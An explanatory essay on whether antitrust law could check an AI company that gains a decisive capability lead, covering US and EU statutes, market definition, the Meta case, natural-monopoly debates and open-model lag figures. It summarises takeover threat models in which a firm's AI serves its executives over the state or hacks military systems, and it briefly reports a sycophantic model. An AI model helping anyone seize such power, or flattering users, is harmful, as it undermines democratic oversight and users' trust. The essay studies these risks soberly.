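# Whether antitrust law can check a firm that gains a decisive AI capability lead

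## What a decisive AI lead is and what antitrust law does

Antitrust law prohibits restraints of trade, monopolization and harmful mergers. Outside the United States it is usually called competition law. The American version dates from 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce it, describes the law's basic aim as protecting "the process of competition for the benefit of consumers", so that firms have strong incentives to run efficiently and keep prices down and quality up. The statutes are short and general, and courts have applied them to oil, photocopier repairs and computer operating systems.

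Artificial intelligence is a harder case. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and so far their systems have been fairly close in capability. If one company pulled far ahead, could antitrust law restrain it before its lead became lasting power?

### Leads, decisive leads and entrenchment

A *capability lead* is the gap between what one firm's best AI can do and what its nearest rival's can do. This includes systems a firm has built but not released, so a firm could have a large lead without its customers knowing. People often state a lead as the number of months the runner-up would need to match the leader's current AI, but a month of progress brings more capability at some times than at others.

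A lead is *decisive* when it is so large that rivals, and perhaps governments, can no longer constrain the firm that holds it. This is far more than commercial success. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Even the largest companies obey court orders and depend on suppliers who can refuse to sell to them.

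*Entrenchment* is the point after which a lead sustains itself, so that ordinary competition or law no longer reverses it. A decisive lead need not be entrenched. A firm might be beyond anyone's control for half a year and then lose its advantage when a rival works out the same method. Some entrenched leads are harmless, such as a permanent but modest edge in transcription software. People worry about a lead that is both decisive and entrenched, which would have to be stopped before it became entrenched.

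None of these is a legal term. American courts look for monopoly power and European authorities look for dominance, and it is unclear how well either concept matches a lead in capability.

### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, described one route in a 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, starting with dependence on AI. Cotra argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and patch security holes, because other people's AI can find the same holes. Auditors may come to need it to catch fast, high-volume fraud, and police forces to counter drones. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely on AI for defence against everyone else's.

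For the last couple of years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other, and Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". If AI systems become good enough to take over AI research, a point Cotra calls AI research parity, each generation of AI would speed up work on the next, and a lead of the same few months would mean a much wider gap in ability. Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company slightly ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

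Together, the two might leave ordinary institutions and every other AI system no match for the leader's AI. Only the company's own AI could then provide adequate protection against it, so law enforcement and the military would rely wholly on one supplier. If that supplier had trained its AI to follow the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, a private person would control the state's police and military. This worry is separate from the better-known one that AI systems might escape human control, because the leader's power would be a problem even if its AI did exactly as its makers wished.

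In another version of the essay's scenario, the company sells its most advanced AI to nobody, including the government, and uses it internally. Cotra thinks it plausible that a firm with a vast workforce of such systems could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research institute Forethought, describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could hack military systems, plan political strategy and search for weak points in constitutional safeguards. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has sketched a scenario, recounted in an 80,000 Hours interview, in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

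This scenario happens only if AI takes over most AI research, the resulting acceleration is steep, and the leader keeps its methods from leaking for long enough. Cotra repeatedly says that the outcome depends on "takeoff speeds", the rate at which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Cotra considers antitrust law's traditional goal of keeping several competitors in the field, though not antitrust law itself. Having multiple companies at the same level would prevent any one of them from dominating, but it would also tighten the race and leave less slack for safety work. Cotra also doubts that anyone could engineer such a balance precisely. Cotra prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

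A firm can also become entrenched by a slower and more familiar route, without any sudden acceleration. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) identifies four chokepoints in the AI supply chain: computing power, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach users. Large technology companies control much of all four, and Corrigan argues that they have the means and the motive to use that control to choose which newcomers survive. The danger, in Corrigan's account, is that the market becomes hard to change while policymakers wait.

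### The American statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid a great deal of normal business (two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense), and the Supreme Court decided long ago that it covers only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or rigging bids, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts accept no justification for them. Because Section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties, a company that acts entirely alone cannot violate it, however big it is.

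Section 2 is the part that applies to a single firm. Under the U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023), anyone who monopolizes, or attempts or conspires to monopolize, any part of interstate or foreign trade commits a felony. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. In practice, most enforcement is civil, and prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price-fixing.

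The statute does not define "monopolize", so the courts have defined it. The standard test, which the Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* quotes, has two parts. The firm must possess monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have acquired or kept that power wilfully rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Monopoly power means the power to control prices or exclude competition. The relevant market is the set of products and places among which buyers can reasonably switch. Because the second part of the test requires fault, American law does not recognise "no fault" monopolization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* (2006).

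A firm that does not yet have a monopoly can still be liable for attempted monopolization. A plaintiff must prove that the firm engaged in anticompetitive conduct, had a specific intent to gain a monopoly, and had a "dangerous probability" of success.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The words "may be" mean that a likely effect is enough. Since 1976, companies planning large deals have had to notify the government in advance, and the FTC can ask a court to hold up a merger while the agency examines it. Section 7 applies only to acquisitions, so it does not cover a lead that a firm builds in its own laboratories.

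Section 5 of the FTC Act, also from 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition". Every violation of the Sherman Act also violates Section 5. The section extends to some harmful practices that fit none of the older categories, so its limits are vague.

### Who enforces them

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC both enforce federal antitrust law. Only the Justice Department can obtain criminal sanctions, and only the FTC can bring cases under the FTC Act. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. Private parties can sue for three times their losses or for a court order against the conduct. The FTC notes that businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits.

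The balance among these enforcers shifted on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President may remove FTC commissioners at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to the National Law Review, the decision left the FTC, which was designed to have five commissioners from both parties, with two, both from the President's party. The White House now firmly controls both federal agencies, so a federal case against a leading AI company would depend heavily on whether the President wanted one.

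States and private plaintiffs do not need that permission. By September 2026 state attorneys general had become the country's "top antitrust cops", according to *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement* (Primack, 2026). They were challenging Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had approved without conditions. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Antitrust Division, wanted the states involved when a merger harms local markets, but said of national mergers that "we expect to lead". A dominant AI company would presumably count as national.

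### Article 102 in Europe

The nearest European equivalent of Section 2 is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the "abuse" of a dominant position. The European Commission and the member states' competition authorities and courts enforce it. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a firm is dominant when its economic strength lets it prevent effective competition and behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and consumers.

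In Europe, as in America, a dominant position is lawful if the firm won it on its merits. But European law gives a dominant firm a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The treaty's examples of abuse include unfair prices and limiting "technical development to the prejudice of consumers" (European Union, 2016). American law has no counterpart to the rule on unfair prices, and the FTC says that a monopolist may charge high ones. However, Section 2 can apply to a firm that is still trying to gain a monopoly, while Article 102 applies only to a firm that is already dominant.

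### Three test firms

Whether these laws could restrain an AI leader depends heavily on what the leader does. Imagine three firms whose best models are equally far ahead of every rival's.

**Firm A** wins its rivals' customers, perhaps including police forces and armies, only by selling a far better model. It supplies anyone who pays, signs no exclusive contracts and buys no competitors.

**Firm B** sells the same model but also restricts its rivals' access to what they need. It contracts with chipmakers for most of their upcoming supply, pays phone makers and software platforms to carry only its assistant, and buys start-ups that might have caught up. These actions target the chokepoints that Corrigan describes.

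**Firm C** sells nothing from its best model. Its staff use the model in-house for AI research and whatever else the company finds useful. The firm may keep selling an older model, and to an outsider it could look like an ordinary competitor with an ordinary market share.

Firm C has a historical parallel in AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. According to Corrigan, AT&T invented the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fibre-optic cable at Bell Labs but held them back for fear of undermining its own business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made the company license its patents, more than 7,800 of them, royalty-free. But AT&T was already a monopolist in a visible market, and Firm C might not be.

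Real companies will mix these patterns. But the pure cases are useful because the lead is the same size in all three, so any difference in how the law treats them must come from the firms' conduct.

### The sceptic's argument

Some experienced people think existing competition policy is a poor fit for AI. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, draw that lesson from the government's case against Google. They want the policy rebuilt. A thoroughgoing sceptic goes further and holds that antitrust law cannot do this job, for reasons that fit into four premises and a conclusion:

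1. Winning on the merits is lawful. A firm that gains a monopoly because its product is better has broken no antitrust law, however large the monopoly.
2. Where a firm does break the law, proving it and obtaining an effective remedy takes years.
3. AI moves in months, so a lead can become decisive and then entrenched while a single case is still running.
4. The law's aims stop at markets. It protects competition for the sake of buyers, and power over an army or a government is not its subject.
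5. Therefore antitrust law comes too late to stop a decisive AI lead, or does not reach it at all.

On this argument, antitrust law fails to check each firm for a different reason. Firm A has done nothing wrong. Firm B probably has, but the court rules only after the firm has entrenched itself. Firm C gains its power outside any market, so there are no buyers whom a court could find to have been harmed. No single response would therefore work for all three. Faster courts would help against Firm B but not Firm A. A broader view of what antitrust law is for might bring Firm C within reach, but the case against it could still take years.

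## When a lead in AI capability counts as monopoly power

In a monopolization case against any of the three firms, the plaintiff would have to prove that the firm has monopoly power. A firm can be far ahead technically without having it, because monopoly power depends on what buyers would do if the firm charged more. Suppose one company's model is much better than the next best. Customers who want help with emails would still leave if it cost much more, because the next best model writes good emails too. A bank that needs the strongest available defence against hackers might pay almost anything, because no other model would meet its need.

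In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the FTC's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that a firm has monopoly power if its most profitable price is substantially above the competitive one. A plaintiff can prove this directly by showing that the firm charges such a price, but such proof is rare. Usually the plaintiff defines a relevant market and shows that the firm has a dominant share of it, protected by barriers to entry.

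### How courts draw a market

How a court defines the market often decides the case. Defendants prefer a broad market, the Congressional Research Service notes, because every substitute the court includes reduces their share. The Supreme Court's guidance has supported both narrow and broad definitions. In 1953, in a passage the Mercatus Center quotes, it told courts to exclude products to which "only a limited number of buyers will turn" after a reasonable change in price. Three years later it put cellophane in the same market as other flexible wrapping.

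The leading method for defining a market is now the *hypothetical monopolist test*. The court takes a group of products and supposes that a single firm sold all of them. If that firm would maximize its profits by raising the price by a small but significant amount, commonly 5%, and keeping it there, the group is a market. If too many buyers would leave, the group is too narrow, so the court adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test. In the District Court's example, pencils and pens share a market if a 5% rise in the price of pencils would drive too many buyers to pens. The official wording, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, also covers any "other worsening of terms", which matters for products that compete on quality.

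A simple version of the arithmetic goes as follows. Say a product sells for $100 and each sale costs the seller $40, which leaves a margin of 60%. A monopolist of that product makes $6,000 on 100 sales. If it raises the price by 5%, it makes $65 on each sale and needs only about 92.3 sales to earn the same $6,000. It can therefore lose up to 7.7% of its sales before the rise stops paying. Economists call this the *critical loss*. For a price rise of x% and a margin of m%, the formula is

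x / (x + m) = 5 / (5 + 60) ≈ 7.7%.

If buyers would take more than 7.7% of their purchases elsewhere, the market is wider than the product. This threshold, called the critical loss, falls as the margin rises, and is 5.9% at a margin of 80%. Training costs come before the first sale and are not counted in this margin, so AI margins could be high, and the market might be wider than the product even if only a few customers would leave.

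### Market shares and barriers to entry

No fixed market share makes a firm a monopoly. The best-known benchmarks come from a 1945 appeals court ruling on the aluminium producer Alcoa: 90% is enough, 60% to 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly not enough. The District Court surveyed later cases and found that the Supreme Court has never attributed monopoly power to a firm with less than 75%. Lower courts generally look for 70% to 80%, although one appeals court has put the starting point at 65%. Even for a charge of attempted monopolization, a court needs a market to judge whether the firm was dangerously close to monopolizing it.

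A high market share is weak evidence of monopoly power if new rivals can quickly take it away. This is why courts ask about barriers to entry, and why the District Court counted Meta's shrinking share against the FTC. In AI, the obvious barriers are the chokepoints that Corrigan identified, such as computing power and data. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments to DOJ on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that data is much of a barrier. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, yet in April 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, then called Bard. These figures are old and do not bear on computing power. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues more broadly against treating high shares as lasting power, citing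 Nokia and BlackBerry, which seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived.

A firm's market share can also differ from its technical standing. According to the same comments to the Justice Department, ChatGPT receives about 60% of visits to online AI tools, which measures its popularity rather than its capability. A firm could have by far the best model and only a modest share because customers are slow to switch or because it lacks the chips to serve them all. By the usual guideposts, it would not have monopoly power until its share grew to reflect its technical lead.

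### The cellophane problem

The hypothetical monopolist test is prone to a well-known error called the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the government accused du Pont of monopolizing cellophane. The Supreme Court ruled for du Pont by four votes to three, reasoning that the market included other flexible wrappings because buyers could switch to them. But the Court had looked at switching at the price du Pont was already charging. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), which supports the FTC's appeal against Meta, argues that this was already a monopoly price. Cellophane cost two to seven times as much as the other materials, and their prices did not respond to its price.

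The arithmetic above shows why this misleads. Suppose a firm has already set its most profitable price and has a margin of 60%. Its buyers must be ready to cut their purchases by about 1.67% for each 1% rise in price (1 divided by 0.6), because if they were less sensitive, the firm would have gained by charging more. Raising the price another 5% would therefore lose it roughly 8% of its sales, slightly more than the critical loss of 7.7%. The increase would be unprofitable, so the test would suggest that the firm faces close competition even if it is a monopolist. To avoid this error, the test has to start from the competitive price, which is hard to know once a monopoly exists.

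The professors say that the ordinary test suits cases where no monopoly exists yet, such as most mergers and attempts to monopolize. This is a reason to define the AI market early, while several companies have similar capabilities and their prices are roughly competitive.

### The Meta judgment and the appeal

The choice of market decided the Meta case. The FTC alleged a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, that included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. The FTC calculated that Meta had 85% of the time people spent in that market (Reason, *The Federal Trade Commission Won't Give Up Its Crusade Against Meta*, 2026). When the court added TikTok and YouTube, Meta's share fell to about 30%. Even with only TikTok added, the FTC's own expert put the share at 54%.

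The court relied mainly on evidence of what people do when an app becomes more expensive or disappears. Meta's expert recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. More of that time went to YouTube than to any other app. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, Americans spent 58% to 72% more time on Instagram. The court acknowledged that none of this evidence was a true 5% test. People who switch to another app during an outage might not do so over a small loss of quality.

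The District Court also held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has monopoly power now. The FTC Act lets the agency seek an injunction when a firm "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the court read the present tense strictly. It accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market when the FTC sued in 2020. The court had not mentioned TikTok in its early rulings, but by the trial TikTok was Meta's fiercest rival.

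This rule could seriously weaken a case about AI, where the products in a complaint might be obsolete by the trial. It could also help the government, since a lead that grew during the case would count. The holding rests on the FTC's own statute, so it would not necessarily apply to the Justice Department or to private plaintiffs seeking compensation for past losses.

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. It told the appeals court that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of decision (MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). The District Court, however, had cited a 2023 ruling from the same district as reaching the same result. The District of Columbia and 28 states want the date of the complaint to govern because that would better deter misconduct (filing quoted in MLex, *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC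 in Meta monopoly suit*, 2026). The economics professors warn that a monopolist could otherwise delay a case until the market had changed, or expand into a neighbouring market and then claim that the two had always been a single market.

The professors also accuse the court of repeating the cellophane error. For example, the court had cited, in Meta's favor, a figure showing that people who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on Facebook. The court reasoned that ads hardly affected people's choices and so could not be distorting the evidence of switching. The professors reply that if removing ads increases use so little, Meta profits by keeping them, which is consistent with monopoly power. The figure is compatible with both interpretations, so it does little to settle the dispute.

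Meta answers that friends' posts are now less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case in October.

### Which products compete with a frontier model

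The International Center for Law & Economics, which is wary of intervention, argues that there is no single AI market and that AI products may compete with products that contain no AI. This seems right, but it does not mean that every AI market is broad. The breadth of the market probably depends on the use. A firm that controlled every frontier model could not raise its prices much for routine work, because customers could use cheaper models instead, so those models belong in the same market. But cheaper models are not a substitute at any price for work that only the best models can do, such as finding a flaw in well-defended software.

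Much then depends on whether the seller can identify customers with hard tasks and charge them more. If everyone pays the same rate, a price rise would drive away customers with routine work, and that risk protects the rest. Charging more for hard tasks alone removes this protection. Courts have long treated distinct customers and distinct prices as signs of a separate market.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also hold prices down. Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Antitrust Division quoted in the same comments, thought that two or three sufficiently good open models might be enough to constrain the commercial ones. But if one firm pulls far ahead, open models and other companies' commercial models stop being good substitutes for its model in demanding work. The relevant market then includes fewer competing products, and the leader's share of it rises.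 A very large lead is therefore easier to treat as monopoly power than a small one, provided that the firm sells the model.

The cellophane problem could do the most harm when the substitute for AI is human labour. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it, and competing AI companies would do it for $5. One company gets far ahead and charges $98. A further 5% rise would bring the price to $102.90 and send customers back to human workers, so a test that starts from $98 would wrongly include human labour in the market and give the company a tiny share of it. A defendant's lawyers would present this version. The test should start from the competitive price, where a 5% rise from $5 to $5.25 would send nobody back to human workers. The correct market is therefore AI alone, and the company has a monopoly of it.

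### When the lead shows up as quality

A leading firm might never raise its prices. Where a product is free, courts can instead ask whether a hypothetical monopolist would make it about 5% worse than it would be under competition. In AI, that might mean tighter usage limits, slower answers, or a weaker model than the firm could have released. But "5% worse" has no clear meaning for a model. A score 5% lower on some test could be trivial, or it could mean the model misses a security flaw it would otherwise have found. The District Court described the test only as a way to identify the question to ask.

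The FTC tried to prove Meta's monopoly power directly by pointing to high profits, a growing number of ads and falling user sentiment, but it failed. The court answered that high profits can come from good management or from risky research that succeeded, and that the apps had steadily improved. It conceded that an improving app might still be worse than it would be under stronger competition, but called direct proof of this "elusive". That defence could be even stronger for an AI leader. If its models got better every few months, a plaintiff would have to show that competition would have improved them faster, without a comparable rival to measure against.

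So a case would probably depend on market share, which would have to be measured in some unit. Revenue is the natural one for paid services. The court in the Meta case preferred time spent, because people use several free apps and a count of users would include the same person several times. Time spent would be a poor measure for AI, since a more capable model may finish the same job in a tenth of the time.

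### A model that nobody can buy

Firm C's best model has no price or customers. The market analysis is the same whether the firm holds it back out of caution or ambition.

The hypothetical monopolist test is based on a firm that is the only "present and future seller" of a group of products. If Firm C never sells its better model, no buyers can switch away from it and there is no market share to calculate. Firm C might have an unremarkable 25% share of the market for the older model it does sell. A plaintiff could argue that Firm C still has monopoly power in that market, because it could release the better model tomorrow and take all of it. The usual definition of monopoly power does include the power to exclude competition, and a firm can have a power that it does not use. But courts normally infer monopoly power from market shares. The District Court also quoted a 1920 ruling on U.S. Steel,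 in which the Supreme Court looked to what the company "has now power to do and is doing", and Firm C has the power but is not using it.

Firm C's power is more likely to be visible in the industries where it uses the model. If it designs drugs or writes business software and wins 80% of one of those markets, with real barriers to entry, it has monopoly power there under the ordinary rules, even though nobody else can buy the model. Firm C could also gain power as a buyer, for example of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice has an equivalent test for mergers of buyers, based on a hypothetical single buyer instead of a single seller.

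A plaintiff who took this route would need to prove a separate market in each industry, and could do so only after Firm C's share there had grown. A firm that took 40% of each of twenty industries would be very powerful but would fall well short of the usual threshold in each. And if Firm C used its model mainly to build a better model, as in Cotra's scenario, there might be no affected industry to examine until the lead was decisive.

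## Whether one firm's lead in AI would last

A lead in AI can fade, whereas the sceptic's argument assumes that it will become entrenched before a court can act. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that sixteen AI labs had built better models by November 2024. A monopolization suit over GPT-4's lead would probably have lasted longer than the lead itself. If future leads fade as quickly, there will be little for antitrust law to correct.

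### The natural monopoly argument

The main reason to expect a lasting lead comes from the cost of building AI. A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Economists write the condition as

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2),

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the amounts that two separate firms would produce. They call costs with this property *subadditive*.

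A natural monopoly usually arises when a large fixed cost is combined with a small cost for each extra unit, as with a railway. AI looks similar, since training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap. The law professor Tejas Narechania made this case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek extended it to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They added that one such model can both plan holidays and check code, so a single firm can spread its training costs over many industries.

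Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs $100 a year. One firm with 200 million customers spends $30 billion. If two firms split those customers evenly, they spend $20 billion each, or $40 billion in total, because both pay for training.

Two such firms may also not both survive. If their models are interchangeable, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $100, and then neither recovers its $10 billion. Eventually one leaves the market and the other raises its price. Korinek and Vipra describe the same pattern among early digital platforms, where many firms entered, lost money for years, and then failed or were bought until one or a few remained. In 2024 they thought AI companies were already competing almost this hard, at prices that barely covered the cost of running their models.

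The fixed cost has also been growing. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost nearly $30 billion in three years. Fewer firms could afford to stay at the frontier unless the market grew as fast. Korinek and Vipra expect the market to grow too, but say it is unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

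### Data, chips and people

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) also describe a feedback loop in data. The first firm to win customers learns from how they use its product, improves the product, and so wins more customers. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such a firm "may gain an insurmountable lead".

The loop is probably weaker in AI than in social media. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Korinek and Vipra also report a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that lasting market power depends heavily on whether firms can buy data from one another. *Is Data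 Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls the authorities' concerns about data "unjustified and overstated".

Chips are a more serious obstacle. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, according to a February 2024 estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power. Skilled people are also scarce, because learning to build a frontier model takes years. Those who can do it like to work where computing power is plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from the leader.

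### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib's law review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) begins with the size of the market, because a fixed cost matters only in relation to demand. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, compared with roughly $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025.

If the example above had ten times as many customers, one firm would spend $210 billion and two firms would spend $220 billion between them. The second firm still adds $10 billion, but that is now less than 5% of what one firm would spend alone, where before it was a third. The inequality still holds because a second training run always costs something, so the essay's title overstates the point a little. But buyers might gladly pay 5% more to have a choice of suppliers.

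Their figure for fixed costs is probably too low, though, because it covers a training run but leaves out most of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib attribute the AI companies' heavy losses mainly to research, development and growth. Research is a fixed cost too, and a firm has to keep paying for it to stay at the frontier.

The central step in Goldstein and Salib's essay is *fast-following*, in which a competitor cheaply trains a model that is "just as good" as the leader's six months later. They argue that this is possible because the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a model that is nearly as good as the best costs far less. They argue by analogy that the first railway would not have kept its monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

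If the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months, a firm that waits six months to match the leader saves only about 40%. To save more, it has to settle for a slightly worse model. If doubling performance takes 100 times the computing power, a model 90% as good as the leader's costs about half as much to train. Together, the two savings bring the cost down to about 30% of what the leader paid. For a $10 billion training run, that is still $3 billion, and customers with the hardest tasks might need the leader's full performance.

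Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and was worse, but it came out 21 months before V3. The six-month lag refers to a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, whose training cost they do not give. The $5 million also excludes the cost of DeepSeek's research. Goldstein and Salib answer that the research is now done, so anyone can repeat the result at that price. This is true because DeepSeek published its methods, which a leading firm need not do.

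Until late 2024, AI companies improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and simulated environments, which a company's engineers can build without data from many users. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic.

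The advantage a leading firm gets from its users' data could return in a new form. Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that companies with closed models could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine an AI learning an electrician's trade by watching video and directing a person's hands, and they do not rule out that user data will become a bottleneck.

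### Whether some market power is useful

Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that a little monopoly power might be good. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on innovation. As Goldstein and Salib describe that work, firms innovate most when they face enough competition, but not so much that they cannot profit from what they invent. AI may be near that point. About four firms compete at the frontier and may earn unusually high profits until followers compete those profits away and the leaders have to invent something else. Goldstein and Salib would therefore do nothing about AI market power for now, and particularly oppose utility-style regulation.

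This argument depends on rivals catching up quickly. If they never catch up, the leader keeps the profits and loses much of its reason to innovate. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model the harm that lasting market power in AI could cause. They find that displaced workers may suffer a "double harm": their real wages may fall when cheap AI arrives, and they may lose again when its price rises.

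In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a monopolist typically charges businesses both for access to AI and for each use of it. The usage fee raises their costs, and the access fee keeps some of them out of the market, which leaves consumers with less variety. Capping one fee leads the monopolist to collect more through the other. The monopolist cannot raise usage fees without limit, because at some point businesses would rather employ people. Athey and Scott Morton treat AI as an import, so their results fit a country that buys AI from abroad better than they fit the United States.

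Goldstein and Salib argue that AI companies could be powerful even if they face competition. They describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, earn margins of about 1%, and have no monopoly power, but are still "immensely powerful".

### How large the gaps were in late 2026

The leading companies remain close, as Cotra observed. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model in the past two or three years.

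Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight release and the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on a capability index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Several earlier flagship releases were also about two to six months behind at launch. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by December 3.

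Other measurements vary with the test:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose data is public | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose data is private | 8–10 months |

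Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, so the gap may have widened slightly. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the longer lags on private tests may be closer to what customers experience on new problems. The lag in cybersecurity matters because defence against hackers is one of the uses in which a lead could become decisive.

The gap between open and closed models was once much wider. On a composite of four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, also an open model, scored 94.1, while GPT-4o scored 95.5.

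All this supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that a model does not stay special for long, but it does not show that the leading *firm* will lose its place. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Similarly, Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that there would be very few leaders, with intense competition behind them. A firm could stay four months ahead for decades while others copied every model it released. Its lead would be entrenched, but at the current pace of progress four months is probably too short to be decisive.

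### Chatbot shares

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below half for the first time in 2026 (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, June 2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3%, according to a Russian news report, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026).

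Another firm, Graphite, produced a very different estimate, that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). Both estimates can be right. Sensor Tower's percentages match its counts of users (1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million), so a person with two apps seems to count twice, even if they rarely open one of them. Graphite counts sessions, which gives more weight to heavy users.

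The choice would matter a great deal in court, because a share of 81% is above the level at which judges usually find monopoly power and 46% is far below it. Neither figure includes businesses that build a model into their own software.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Simple arithmetic shows how much more a few months would matter in Cotra's scenario, where AI takes over AI research. One measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an advocate's report, estimates that open models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The leader can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

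2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag of 4.4 months would give a factor of 2^4.4, or about 21.

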